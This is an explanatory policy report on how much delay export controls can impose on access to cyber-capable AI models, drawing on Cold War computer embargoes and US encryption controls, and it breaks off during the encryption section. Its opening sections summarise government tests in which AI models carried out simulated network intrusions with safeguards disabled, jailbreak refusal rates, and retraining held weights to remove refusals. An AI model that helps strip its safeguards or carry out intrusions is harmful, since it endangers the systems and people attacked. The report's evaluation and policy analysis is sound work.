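# How Much Delay Export Controls on Cyber-Capable AI Models Can Buy

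## What an export control delays, and how delay is measured

An export control is a law that requires a government licence before goods, software or know-how go to certain foreign places or persons. Governments apply these laws to weapons and to dual-use items, which have both civilian and military or otherwise harmful uses. They have now begun to apply them to artificial intelligence (AI) models that can break into computer systems. Such a control can delay a determined buyer but seldom stops one permanently, so the practical question is how long the delay lasts.

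### What the models can do

A cyber-capable model can find and exploit software flaws, or run multi-step intrusions, at or near the level of skilled people. An attacker usually begins with access to one machine, then looks for a weakness, writes or adapts a program to exploit it, collects passwords, moves to the next machine and repeats the process until they can reach the target. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges to see whether a model can carry out such an intrusion alone.

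AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on the hardest range so far, which has stronger security than the institute's earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it without human help in every completed run, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. As recently as April 2026, AISI had reported the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended network.

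Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest of GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, but also that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the test shows what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get out of them.

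That last condition matters a great deal for export policy. A trained model consists of its model weights, the learned numbers that a developer stores in a file, and whoever holds the file can run and alter the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells only hosted access, which means customers use the model over the internet and the developer can monitor them or cut them off. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model.

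Hosted access gives the developer several places to intervene. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of tests built to trick it into forbidden hacking help, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applies a stricter limit to accounts that it judges to be higher risk, and monitors more of what those users do. Someone who holds the weights faces none of this. They run the model on their own machines, out of the developer's sight, and can retrain it until it stops refusing. Nor can anyone recall the file, whereas hosted access ends on the day the developer closes the account. (The customer may by then have trained another model on the outputs, a technique called distillation, so even hosted access can leak some of the ability.)

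### How a licence works

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers export controls on dual-use items. A company that wants to send a controlled item to a restricted destination applies for a licence, and officials review the item, the buyer and the stated use before deciding.

Dual-use items make that decision hard. *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, then a research arm of the US Congress, gives the example of a large computer sold to the Soviet news agency or airline, which the buyer might reprogram for military work or move to another site. Among the Defense Department's criteria at the time were whether the quantity and design of an item fitted the stated civilian purpose, how difficult diversion would be, and whether the buyer could do it undetected. Officials have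 less evidence to judge the sale of a cyber-capable model, because engineers repairing flaws and intruders exploiting them use it for the same search, and a buyer can misuse it without modifying or moving anything.

The legal meaning of "export" is wider than the everyday one. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* covers shipment or transmission out of the United States in any manner, and also the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Lawyers call such a release a deemed export, because the law treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The deemed export rule leaves out object code, the form of a program that a machine runs, so a foreign engineer at an American firm may use a finished program, while the firm may need a licence to show the engineer its controlled source code. BIS's *Deemed Exports* lists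 universities, research institutions and the computer industry among the usual licence applicants, and notes that the rule exempts permanent residents of the United States.

American law also provides for cases where a control achieves little because the buyer can get a comparable product from a supplier the control does not reach. This is called foreign availability, and BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* sets four conditions for it: the buyer's country can in fact obtain the item, the source is outside American jurisdiction, the quantity is large enough to defeat the control, and the quality is comparable. If an exporter shows all four for an item controlled on national security grounds, the Commerce Secretary lifts the control or approves the licence, unless there is a foreign policy reason not to. The President may override the finding, but must then negotiate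 with the governments of the supplying countries to close off the alternative source.

### Lag and added delay

OTA described a middle position in the American debate of the 1970s, held by people who thought the licensing system worked as long as it delayed the other side's acquisitions or made them difficult and costly. They accepted that a Communist state could eventually get any item it wanted badly enough, either from another supplier or by developing it itself. On this view, the value of a control can be measured by how long it delays an acquisition.

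The lag is the time between the leader gaining a capability and a follower gaining it, whatever the cause. The added delay is the part of the lag that the control causes. A follower may trail by years because it is poor, badly organised or uninterested, and if the control does not lengthen that lag, the added delay is zero.

To find the added delay one has to consider every route, that is, every way of getting the capability: buying it, stealing it, copying it, building it or downloading it. Suppose that each actor takes the fastest route open to it. Then:

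added delay = (time on the fastest route with the control) − (time on the fastest route without it)

In a hypothetical example, a rival state wants a certain cyber-capable model. It could buy the model immediately, download an open-weight equivalent after waiting 5 months for one to appear, build a model in 6 months, or steal the weights in 12.

| Measures in force | Buying | Downloading | Building | Stealing | Fastest route | Added delay |
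|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Ban on buying | closed | 5 | 6 | 12 | 5 | 5 |
| Ban on buying, better protection against theft | closed | 5 | 6 | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Ban on buying, no open-weight equivalent | closed | closed | 6 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| No open-weight equivalent, buying allowed | 0 | closed | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The ban on buying adds 5 months, since the state waits for the download instead. Doubling the time theft takes then adds nothing, because the state was not going to steal the weights anyway. (Protection against theft may still be useful for other reasons, and would add delay if every other route took longer than a year.) The absence of an open-weight equivalent adds one month if buying is banned and nothing otherwise. So one cannot assign each measure a fixed number of months and add them up.

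The added delay also depends on what would have happened without the control. If the developer had already decided, for its own reasons, not to sell to this state, the fastest route would be the download, at 5 months, with or without the control. The control would then add no delay, but an observer who saw only the control and the 5-month lag would attribute the whole lag to it.

A ban may also fail to close the route it targets. If the state can buy access through a front company and needs 2 months to arrange it, the added delay falls from 5 months to 2. The state may also respond by spending heavily on its own laboratories. If that cuts the building time from 6 months to 4, building becomes faster than downloading and the added delay is 4 months.

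Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2009), in *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project*, worked out a much fuller version of this reasoning for a country secretly making a uranium bomb. In their model, one player obstructs a limited set of steps in the project, for instance by embargo, and the other, the bomb-maker, sees this and rearranges the work to finish as early as possible. The bomb-maker can spend extra resources to speed up some steps and choose among three uranium enrichment technologies. The delay is how much the obstruction postpones the earliest possible finishing date.

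Two of their results carry over to the routes above. First, delaying one step can delay the whole project by less. In a small illustration, a 12-week task has two weeks of slack, meaning it can run two weeks late before anything else must wait, so obstructing it for six weeks delays the project by four. Second, a step that every route requires is a valuable target. In their larger case study, with about 200 tasks, every enrichment technology needed a stage called cascade loading, which remained a weak point however much effort the obstructing side could spend. For AI models the nearest equivalent is probably computing hardware, which a state needs whether it downloads, steals or builds a model. But Brown and colleagues had a task list and estimated durations to work from, although they used invented costs, and nobody has a comparably detailed list for a foreign AI programme.

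Route times must also include absorption, the time a recipient needs to learn to use and reproduce an acquired technology. OTA quoted an industrial research director who compared technology transfer to an organ transplant, which the recipient's body has to accept. It also cited an estimate that buying a licence moved the recipient's field forward by 7 to 8 years, compared with 3 to 5 years for buying know-how and 1 to 2 years for joint production with a Western firm. These figures are rough, and OTA warned that the available data could support only crude analysis.

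The value of a month of delay depends on how fast the leader is advancing. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in February 2026 the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months, and that two later models exceeded that trend. At that rate, a follower 5 months behind has a model that can handle tasks about half as long as the leader's model can.

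### Why the world without the control is hard to see

Researchers can observe only one of the formula's two numbers, because once a government has imposed a control, they cannot see how the same follower would have progressed in the same years without it.

Analysts disagree about how much export controls contributed to the Soviet Union's technological lag during the Cold War. Western governments coordinated their controls on trade with the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, and the Soviet Union trailed in important technologies, including computers, by what OTA thought could be a few years at best. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that CoCom, "for all intents and purposes", worked. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) holds that the Soviet Union evaded the controls by smuggling, espionage and shipment through third countries, and that it fell behind for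 reasons other than a failure to obtain key technologies. The Hoover Institution's *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* likewise gives more weight to how a country organises and keeps its talent than to lists of forbidden goods. Merton, in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, observes that scholars tend to attribute the Soviet stagnation to whichever cause they already favoured.

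Researchers cannot observe the delay directly, so they estimate it by other means. The simplest method compares the follower before and after the control, but other things change in the same years. Merton's article in The Foreign Service Journal (2025) lists many of them, including industrial policy, domestic substitution and investment cycles. In one episode that Merton recounts, an American industry's market share recovered to about 50 percent because of policy shifts on commercial space ventures, not export controls.

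A better method adds a comparison group that the control did not affect. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares patent filings in the technology fields affected by American restrictions on China with filings in other fields, before and after the restrictions. American applications in China fell by 12% to 40% relative to the unaffected fields, while applications there from other foreign countries and from Chinese applicants did not fall significantly. This is fairly good evidence that the restrictions changed something, but much weaker evidence of delay, because patent filings are a sign of knowledge moving and don't show when anyone acquired a capability. American firms may have stopped protecting products that they could no longer sell. Also, if the Chinese government moves money and engineers into the restricted fields, the other fields no longer show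 what would have happened without the restrictions.

The acquirer's own records come closest to showing how much delay a control caused. Plans, budgets and purchase requests can reveal which routes officials considered, how long they expected each to take and which one they gave up when they could not get a licence. These records usually become available decades later, if at all. OTA, writing while the controls were in force, could not calculate precisely how much denying a particular technology would harm the Soviet Union, partly because outsiders could not predict Soviet decisions. The records are also biased, because a laboratory director who has missed a deadline has reason to blame the embargo, and a minister who wants to look self-sufficient has reason to deny that it hurt.

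### Whose delay

The same control delays different actors by different amounts, because the time each route takes depends on the actor. Suppose the invented figures for the rival state still hold, a smaller state would need 30 months to build such a model or 24 to steal one, and a criminal group could do neither. If a ban stops all three from buying the model, each downloads the open-weight equivalent and is delayed by 5 months. Without that equivalent, the rival state would build its own model, and its delay would rise by one month to 6. The smaller state would steal one, and its delay would rise by 19 months to 24. The criminal group would have no route left on the list. An open-weight release therefore undoes far more of a control's effect on weak actors than on strong ones, so it matters how quickly such releases come. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind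 the frontier, and it has since measured a narrower gap.

Delay can also vary within a state. OTA noted that Soviet factory managers often had no incentive to adopt new technology, while the armed forces had first call on skilled people and equipment, so a delay measured in civilian industry could overstate the delay to the military.

Criminal groups also differ in that they may hide their identity from the seller. A licence requirement binds the seller, which can comply only if it knows who the customer is. A group that already works under false names may open an account in a permitted country and be using the model within days. The added delay then depends largely on how well the developer checks its accounts and on what the model refuses to do once the group has access.

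## Western controls on computers for the Soviet bloc, 1949 to the 1990s

For more than forty years, Western governments tried to keep advanced computers out of the Soviet bloc, and hidden buyers were a familiar problem. American intelligence agencies repeatedly estimated how far Soviet computing trailed, and recorded how Soviet agencies bought, stole and copied Western machines. Their records allow a rough estimate of the added delay, the part of the Soviet lag that the controls caused.

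### How CoCom worked

Western governments coordinated their controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which began work on 1 January 1950 and met in Paris. It had seven members at first and fifteen by 1953, including West Germany and Japan. Sweden and Switzerland, which were alternative suppliers of some of the controlled products, stayed outside to protect their neutrality but cooperated informally.

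OTA's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), the chapter on CoCom in its study of East-West trade, describes an unusually loose organisation. CoCom had no treaty and probably no written agreement. Members agreed to follow rules they had all accepted, and each government applied them under its own law. Decisions had to be unanimous, so one member could block a proposal, but CoCom could not punish a member that broke the rules. A government could also declare a national interest and sell over the others' objections, which happened about a dozen times in thirty years. More often, a government with a difficult case never brought it to CoCom.

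American aid held the group together in its early years. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, more than three times the value of Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe. Under American law, any country that shipped embargoed goods to the Communist bloc could lose its aid, though no president ever cut off aid for this reason. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, and American leverage had begun to weaken.

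CoCom kept a munitions list, an atomic energy list, and an industrial list for dual-use goods such as computers. Members agreed not to sell some items on the industrial list without special permission, to sell others only in limited quantities, and to sell the rest freely as long as they monitored how the buyer used them. The number of embargoed items rose from 86 in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, then fell to 118 by July 1958 and stood at 149 in 1976.

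CoCom approved nearly all requests for exceptions, which were permissions to sell embargoed items. In 1974 members considered 1,380 requests and rejected 12. In 1977 they considered 1,087 and rejected 31, and the United States had objected to 30 of the 31. The value of approved exceptions grew from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, and computers made up more than half of it in each year from 1974. The United States wanted the strictest embargo but also made about half of the requests, because American firms were often the preferred or only suppliers of the computers. A Soviet customer with a plausible civilian use could therefore often buy an embargoed computer after some months of paperwork.

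### How far behind the Soviet bloc was

A 1983 National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by the American intelligence agencies, put Soviet military technology about five years behind the West overall and Soviet computing five to fifteen years behind the United States. The National Intelligence Council's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* (1984) reproduces the summary. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) went into more detail, comparing when each side first delivered equivalent civilian products.

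| Technology | Soviet lag behind the United States, in years |
|---|---|
| Semiconductor memory | 3 to 5 |
| Microprocessors | 4 to 6 |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4 to 6 |
| Magnetic core memory, an older type | about 5 |
| Large software systems | 5 to 10 |
| Mainframes, the large general-purpose computers | 7 to 8 |
| Supercomputers | at least 9 |
| High-performance magnetic disks | about 10 |

First-delivery dates make the Soviet lag look shorter than it was, because a factory may turn out a few poor copies of a product years before it can make good ones in quantity. The CIA thought that accounting for quantity, quality and value for money would add about four years to the estimated lag in mainframes. This probably explains why a 1986 CIA report, which Merton cites, put the Soviet semiconductor industry eight to nine years behind, when the dates for individual chips suggest three to six.

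A US National Academies panel reviewed the intelligence, including classified material. Its report, *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* (1987), put the Soviet Union about five to ten years behind the West in most dual-use technology, with no sign that it was catching up. A second panel reached a similar estimate for 1990, when the Soviet bloc was already breaking up.

Soviet computer technology lagged behind American technology by less in weapons than in laboratories. According to the National Intelligence Council, the Soviet Union took an average of six fewer years than the United States to move computer technology into deployed military systems, because it modernised its weapons more often.

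### Copying IBM's System/360

The Soviet Union started close behind the West in computing. According to Seymour Goodman's *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (1979), it had a working stored-program electronic computer in 1951, two years after Britain, and in 1953 became the third country to manufacture computers in series. CoCom's embargo was then near its widest. The gap widened over the next decade and a half, while the embargo list was shrinking.

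Goodman, an American scholar of Soviet computing, attributes much of the gap to Soviet choices. Officials saw computers as machines for scientific calculation and saw little need for them in offices and factories. The armed forces did not demand better machines, though they could have. Western firms had quickly learned how to make transistors, yet the transistor version of the main Soviet military computer appeared only in late 1964. Factories made perhaps 3,000 of that computer, in both versions, over about fifteen years, while IBM built more than 14,000 of its comparable 1400 series between 1960 and 1963. The government also restricted foreign travel by its own specialists, who might otherwise have learned a good deal from Western colleagues. The order of events suggests that the controls were not the main cause of the early gap. They may have mattered more later, when the technology had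 become harder to reproduce.

In 1964 and 1965 IBM introduced System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could run the same programs. Customers could move to a larger machine without rewriting everything. Soviet planners wanted a similar family, and they eventually decided to copy IBM's design so that they could use IBM's programs too. After a first attempt failed, partly because Soviet circuits were inadequate, they began a much larger project with their East European allies. It became known as Ryad, Russian for "row" or "series".

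Goodman judges that the Soviet bloc took as long to copy IBM's System/360 family as IBM had taken to create it, and that the copies were less reliable. A Soviet official first mentioned the project in public in December 1967. Visitors to exhibitions in Bulgaria and Poland saw prototypes of a small model in 1971, and Moscow announced production in January 1972. The factory in Minsk made a small batch, but within two months it had the machine back for redesign. In May 1973 Moscow exhibited six of the seven planned models, of which only three were in production. The largest model did not reach production until 1977. The CIA found that both this generation and the next, a copy of IBM's System/370, reached their first customers about seven to eight years after the originals.

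CoCom's controls can explain only part of those years. Goodman saw no effective way to deny the bloc IBM's software or its documentation, because thousands of customers around the world had both and much of the information was in print. Several East European countries had legally bought small and medium System/360 computers and joined SHARE, the main association of IBM's customers, and their engineers met Western colleagues at conferences. Most of the time went into design and manufacturing. The bloc's engineers copied the functions of IBM's machines but not their circuits, so they had to develop their own electronics and learn to produce them in quantity. Then they had to make the products of dozens of institutes and factories in several countries work together.

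The controls could still have slowed that work. CoCom embargoed much of the equipment for making chips and disks, and Soviet weakness in both limited what the copied machines could do. Goodman notes that most Ryad installations had little more than half the planned memory, which was one reason their users adapted fewer of IBM's programs than the planners had hoped. An embargo on hardware could delay the use of software that nobody could keep from the Soviet Union.

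### Smuggling

Soviet buyers also evaded the controls. The best-known smuggler was Richard Mueller, a West German. The National Academies reported in 1987 that he at one point had more than 75 front companies in Western Europe and the United States. Between 1978 and 1983 he delivered computers and chip-making equipment worth many millions of dollars. In late 1983 he tried to ship seven VAX computers, which the Soviet Union wanted for designing chips, through companies in South Africa and West Germany. Swedish and West German officials seized much of the shipment, but some of it got through.

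The Defense Department counted more than 2,500 pieces of Western chip-making equipment that the Soviet Union acquired between the early 1970s and the early 1980s. Its *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) describes two separate programmes, one that sought single items to study and copy, and another that bought production machinery in larger numbers for factories. (Robert Gates, then a senior CIA official, hinted in a covering letter that his own agency had prepared the paper.)

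Stealing a computer did not give the Soviet Union the ability to make more. The CIA estimated that a Soviet team would need one to four years to learn to reproduce a Western microprocessor, whereas a novice could copy a stolen program at once. The 1987 Academies panel thought that stealing a few units of most products had little military value. Even American firms with full access to the process and equipment needed considerable time to duplicate a product in a foreign subsidiary. The panel made an exception for "keystone equipment", the machinery that makes other things, such as precision grinders for ball bearings, because a handful of these machines could raise the output of a whole industry.

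### Failures of absorption

The Soviet Union often made poor use of what it did obtain. In the mid-1970s it bought a complete factory from a Japanese firm to make plated-wire memory, a durable type of computer memory suited to military equipment, along with enough documentation to build duplicate plants. The firm handed over the factory, in Yerevan, in December 1976. The factory was rated to make 120 million bits of memory a year but, according to the CIA, made fewer than 8 million in its first 18 months, under 5 per cent of capacity. The Japanese machinery worked, but the Soviet metals used in it were of low quality. The Japanese firm itself stopped making plated-wire memory in 1976.

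Other cases concern use rather than manufacture. Merton cites a 1975 survey that found 85 per cent of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand on tracing paper, years after Xerox had sold the country 4,000 photocopiers. ChinaTalk describes Soviet archives that show a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism operator and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer. Ministries bid against each other for Western machines, so prices rose and the computers went to whichever ministry won.

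In 1985 the CIA attributed the Soviet lag in computing entirely to internal causes, including rigid planning, production quotas that rewarded quantity over quality, and managers who gained nothing by taking risks. Secrecy led institutes to repeat each other's work, and officials feared that widespread computers would weaken the state's control of information. This list may not show how much the controls mattered, because the CIA was explaining Soviet weaknesses, not evaluating Western policy. The same assessment warned that the Soviet Union could narrow particular gaps, at least for a time, if it got complete factories or detailed production know-how from the West or Japan, which implies that withholding them had some effect.

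According to Merton, the CIA's 1986 report found that export controls were only "possibly" a factor in the semiconductor gap, and attributed the gap more to Soviet production and management. James Noren, a former CIA economist whom Merton quotes, wrote in 2001 that the agency had consistently doubted the value of the controls. The United States often failed to persuade other suppliers to join in, and the Soviet Union usually found substitutes within its own bloc.

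Copying may itself have prolonged the lag. The 1983 intelligence estimate concluded that heavy use of Western designs reinforced Soviet inferiority and dependence. A country that starts copying a machine only after it has succeeded elsewhere, and takes several years to finish, will always be at least that many years behind.

### The best case that the controls worked

The Soviet government evidently thought the controls hurt it. It lobbied hard against them, which Merton calls perhaps the strongest indirect evidence that they were effective. To get around them, the Military Industrial Commission, which oversaw Soviet weapons development, set aside about half a billion roubles a year (roughly $1.4 billion by the Defense Department's conversion) for acquiring Western equipment and documents. Intelligence officers, trade officials and scientists took part in the effort. The government would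 hardly have spent so much on goods it could make just as quickly at home.

In 1981 a KGB officer code-named Farewell gave the West internal records of what Western technology the Soviet agencies wanted, what they obtained and how much they thought it had saved. The Defense Department published many of the figures in 1985. Soviet officials estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter had saved five years in developing a new aircraft radar. Western documents on munitions fuzes saved another project two years. Acquisitions could shorten an advanced research project by up to two years and an early-stage one by as much as five. Total savings in research costs between 1976 and 1980 came to about 1.4 billion roubles.

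If a stolen document can save a project five years, withholding it can delay the project by up to five years. This is the best quantitative argument for the controls. The Defense Department also reported that Soviet agencies satisfied only about a third of their requests each year, and took this as a sign that Western export controls, counterintelligence and industrial security were having an effect.

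There are several reasons to discount these figures. Officials who ran the acquisition programme had an interest in exaggerating its success, as the National Academies pointed out, although the Defense Department considered the estimated savings conservative. More importantly, Soviet and allied intelligence services supplied about 90 per cent of the acquisitions that Soviet officials rated most significant. Many of these were classified documents, such as radar designs, which no exporter could have sold legally even without CoCom. Guards and secrecy laws protected them, so the years saved by stealing them are little evidence of the effect of a licensing rule. The Defense Department also reported that the Soviet Union took about as long as before to field an advanced weapon. The acquired technology made the weapons better and freed money for other projects.

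The Defense Department also commissioned a study, *Assessing the Effect of Technology Transfer on U.S./Western Security* (1985), to estimate what the Soviet Union saved through Western technology and what the West had to spend in response. The 1987 Academies panel and the experts it consulted found the study's methods and conclusions "unconvincing". They called it a useful first step, but thought there was still no persuasive estimate of what the acquired technology was worth.

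The thesis *Minding the Gap* makes a different case for the controls, based on the 1960s. It argues that changes in Western controls produced matching changes in Soviet policy, and that policies on both sides maintained and widened the gap. On this view, the controls and the internal failures can both explain the gap, because a government that expects to be denied foreign technology may organise its industry differently. Goodman's account partly supports this, as he describes a leadership that wanted an independent computer industry and kept its distance from the American-led one.

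### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

The most famous breach of the embargo involved machine tools. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Acquisition of Sensitive Western Technology* (1991) reported that the Soviet Union acquired several high-precision milling machines from Japan's Toshiba Machine Company in late 1983 and early 1984. The Norwegian firm Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk supplied the computer controls and wrote software that let the machines cut complex shapes. The Soviet Union used them to mass-produce quieter propellers, which made its submarines and surface ships substantially harder for the United States to detect and track.

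According to ChinaTalk, the companies sent the goods directly under false descriptions, so they did not need a smuggling network. The Japanese trade ministry recorded an older model that CoCom did not control, and the Norwegian ministry recorded spare parts for a civilian plant. The licensing system had worked as designed, except that officials had to rely on what the sellers told them.

Accounts disagree about when this happened and how much harm it did. According to ChinaTalk, the suppliers adjusted software at the Soviet site between 1982 and 1984. Merton says the affair came to light in 1982, which cannot be right if the Academies' delivery dates are correct. The United States responded with a 1988 law that barred companies from its market for two to five years if they illegally sold embargoed goods. Merton puts the sale at $17 million and cites a damage estimate of $30 billion, but says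 the estimate rested largely on an exaggerated claim that the United States would have to replace all its nuclear submarines.

The Soviet Union had a large navy and a strong reason to make quiet propellers, but it still had not removed this bottleneck on its own when it turned to foreign machines. The embargo on this piece of keystone equipment therefore probably did hold it back, perhaps by years, until two willing sellers supplied the machines under one contract. The length of the delay is unknown because nobody has published an estimate of how long Soviet industry would have needed without the foreign machines.

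### Performance thresholds in the 1990s

Ordinary products made parts of the embargo ineffective before the Cold War ended. In the late 1980s the Soviet Union could legally buy personal computers that firms in Taiwan and South Korea made without controlled American parts. The National Academies noted in 1991 that CoCom had lifted its controls on most personal computers the year before. CoCom closed in 1994.

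The United States continued to control exports of faster computers, using a performance threshold much like those that governments later wrote into rules on AI. Exporters needed a licence for any computer that exceeded a set number of millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1994 the American government raised its supercomputer threshold from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS. From 1996 it applied different thresholds to different groups of countries. For the group that included Russia and China, the threshold was higher for civilian buyers than for military ones.

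| Change announced | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995, in force January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |

The government kept the 1996 limits unchanged for three and a half years, then raised them four times in eighteen months. In 1997, Congress had slowed the process by requiring exporters to give notice before shipping these countries any computer above 2,000 MTOPS, a speed that ordinary business machines were already reaching.

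In *Building on the Basics*, a 1995 study for the American government, Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart argued that a threshold works only if it is above the speed of machines too common to control and below the speed that important military uses require. If common machines become fast enough for those uses, no workable threshold remains. The study estimated that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already beyond control, and that the figure would reach 7,000 by 1997. Goodman and Wolcott repeated the analysis in 1998 with newer machines.

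The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the computer export controls in December 2000 and called them ineffective. The controls focused on individual machines, and a country could get the same performance by linking many uncontrolled computers. The Defense and Commerce Departments could keep raising the performance threshold, but the performance of a single machine no longer showed how much computing power a buyer could assemble.

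These dates give an upper limit on the delay. A civilian buyer in Russia or China who wanted a 10,000 MTOPS computer in January 1996 needed a licence, but by the summer of 1999 such a machine was below the threshold. If the government refused the licence and the buyer could neither smuggle a machine nor link smaller ones, the control delayed that buyer by about three and a half years. For someone who wanted a 50,000 MTOPS machine in early 2000, the delay was about one year.

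### A range for the added delay

The intelligence estimates combine technologies that the West could control with ones it could not. Goodman separated them in a later chapter, *The Impact of U.S. Export Controls on the Soviet Computer Industry*, which covers large scientific computers, magnetic disks, chips, core memory and software. Controls were far more practical for some of these than for others. That difference can be crudely compared with the lags the CIA estimated in 1985.

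Software was the hardest to control, yet the Soviet Union was still five to ten years behind in large software systems, so a lag of that length could arise with almost no effective embargo. Supercomputers were the easiest to control. Cray Research delivered only about seven a year, and the 1987 Academies panel thought a complete embargo was possible only for very expensive items that existed in small numbers. The Soviet lag in supercomputers was at least nine years, which is somewhere between zero and about five years longer than the lag in software.

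That comparison overstates CoCom's effect because supercomputers were also the hardest machines to build, and part of the extra lag would have existed without the controls. It may also understate the effect, because weak hardware held back Soviet software and the embargo may have contributed to the weak hardware.

There is a more direct estimate of the delay caused by an embargo on steel pipe. In 1962 the United States persuaded NATO to embargo large-diameter pipe to obstruct a Soviet oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. West Germany made its firms cancel their contracts, but Britain, Italy and Japan went on selling. OTA reported that the embargo delayed the pipeline by only a year and led the Soviet Union to expand its own pipe-making. Pipe is a much simpler product than a computer, so the estimate is more useful for showing what an embargo achieves when some allies don't join than for judging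 how long controls would delay access to chips.

The ranges below are inferences from this evidence. No source states them.

| Technology | Inferred added delay | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 0 to 1 year | Copies were easy to get and to reproduce |
| Ordinary computers and mainframes | 0 to 2 years | Designs were available, and manufacturing took most of the time |
| Chips | 1 to 3 years | Smugglers brought in equipment, but irregularly and without supplier support |
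| Supercomputers, disks and precision machine tools | 2 to 5 years | Few suppliers, and large gaps in Soviet manufacturing |

For computing as a whole, the controls probably added one to three years to a lag of five to ten. If the CIA was right that Soviet management explains nearly all of the lag, the figure would be closer to one year, or even zero. Three years is more plausible if Soviet factories could have used Western production lines on a large scale, with Western engineers to get them running, but the Yerevan plant is evidence against that.

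## United States controls on encryption, from the 1970s to 2000

Although CoCom could do little to stop software from spreading, the United States tried from the 1970s to 2000 to keep strong encryption software from foreign buyers. Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Banks, companies, private citizens and governments use it to protect information from thieves and spies. The controls held some users back for years but hardly slowed others.

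### Why encryption counted as a munition

For decades after the Second World War, governments and their armed forces bought nearly all encryption equipment, and American law put it on the Munitions List with guns and missiles. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, find this unsurprising for its time, but note that the classification lasted long after businesses had begun to need encryption. (Whitfield Diffie helped to invent modern civilian cryptography. He and Susan Landau worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker with a commercial interest in looser rules.)

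The controls protected signals intelligence, the interception of foreign communications, which in the United States is mainly the work of the National Security Agency (NSA). NSA analysts can learn much less from a message they cannot decrypt.

Governments lost their near-monopoly on encryption in the 1970s. In 1977 the United States adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a published algorithm that originated at IBM, to protect its own sensitive but unclassified data. Around the same time, academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never shared a secret communicate securely over an open line.

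The NSA first tried to restrain encryption research. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), which Congress requested, recounts how an NSA employee warned an engineering society that a talk by Stanford researchers might break the export laws. The researchers gave the talk after the university consulted its lawyers. The NSA also imposed a secrecy order on a Wisconsin professor's patent application. According to Diffie and Landau, the NSA hoped a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on publication, but the committee proposed only that authors voluntarily show their papers to the agency. The government then concentrated on encryption products, which it could control through export law.

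Classifying encryption as a munition made exporting it slow and uncertain. The State Department, which licensed munitions, had no deadline and could refuse on very general grounds, and no court could review its decision. It could also ignore whether similar products were available abroad. The Commerce Department, which licensed dual-use goods, had to take this into account and decide within 120 days. An exporter of munitions also had to name the final customer, which a software company selling through shops and resellers often couldn't do.

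### The 40-bit limit

The government loosened these rules in stages from 1983. By 1990 it had moved control of products that only check a user's identity or detect changes to a file to the Commerce Department. Deciding what to do about products that keep information secret was harder.

Such products commonly use a short secret key to scramble the message and a much longer public key to let the two parties agree on that secret key. In 1992 the software industry and the government agreed that a mass-market program could move to the Commerce Department's easier rules if it used the RC2 or RC4 algorithm with a 40-bit secret key, and if any public key used to agree on the secret key was no longer than 512 bits. The National Research Council committee could find no analysis behind the 40-bit limit and thought it was most likely a political compromise.

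Ordinary companies and private people abroad were generally limited to 40-bit keys, but banks could buy encryption of any strength for financial transactions. American-controlled companies abroad could usually get a licence for stronger products for their own use. O'Reilly's *Political Aspects of Cryptography* describes a similar exception from June 1997, which let Netscape and Microsoft sell banks software with 128-bit keys, also only for financial transactions.

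### What a key length means

An attacker who knows no cleverer method can try every key until the message makes sense. A key of *n* bits is a string of *n* zeros and ones, so there are 2ⁿ possible keys, and each added bit doubles the search:

- 40 bits: 2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion keys
- 56 bits: 2⁵⁶ ≈ 72 quadrillion keys
- 56 bits compared with 40: 2⁵⁶ ÷ 2⁴⁰ = 2¹⁶ = 65,536 times as many keys

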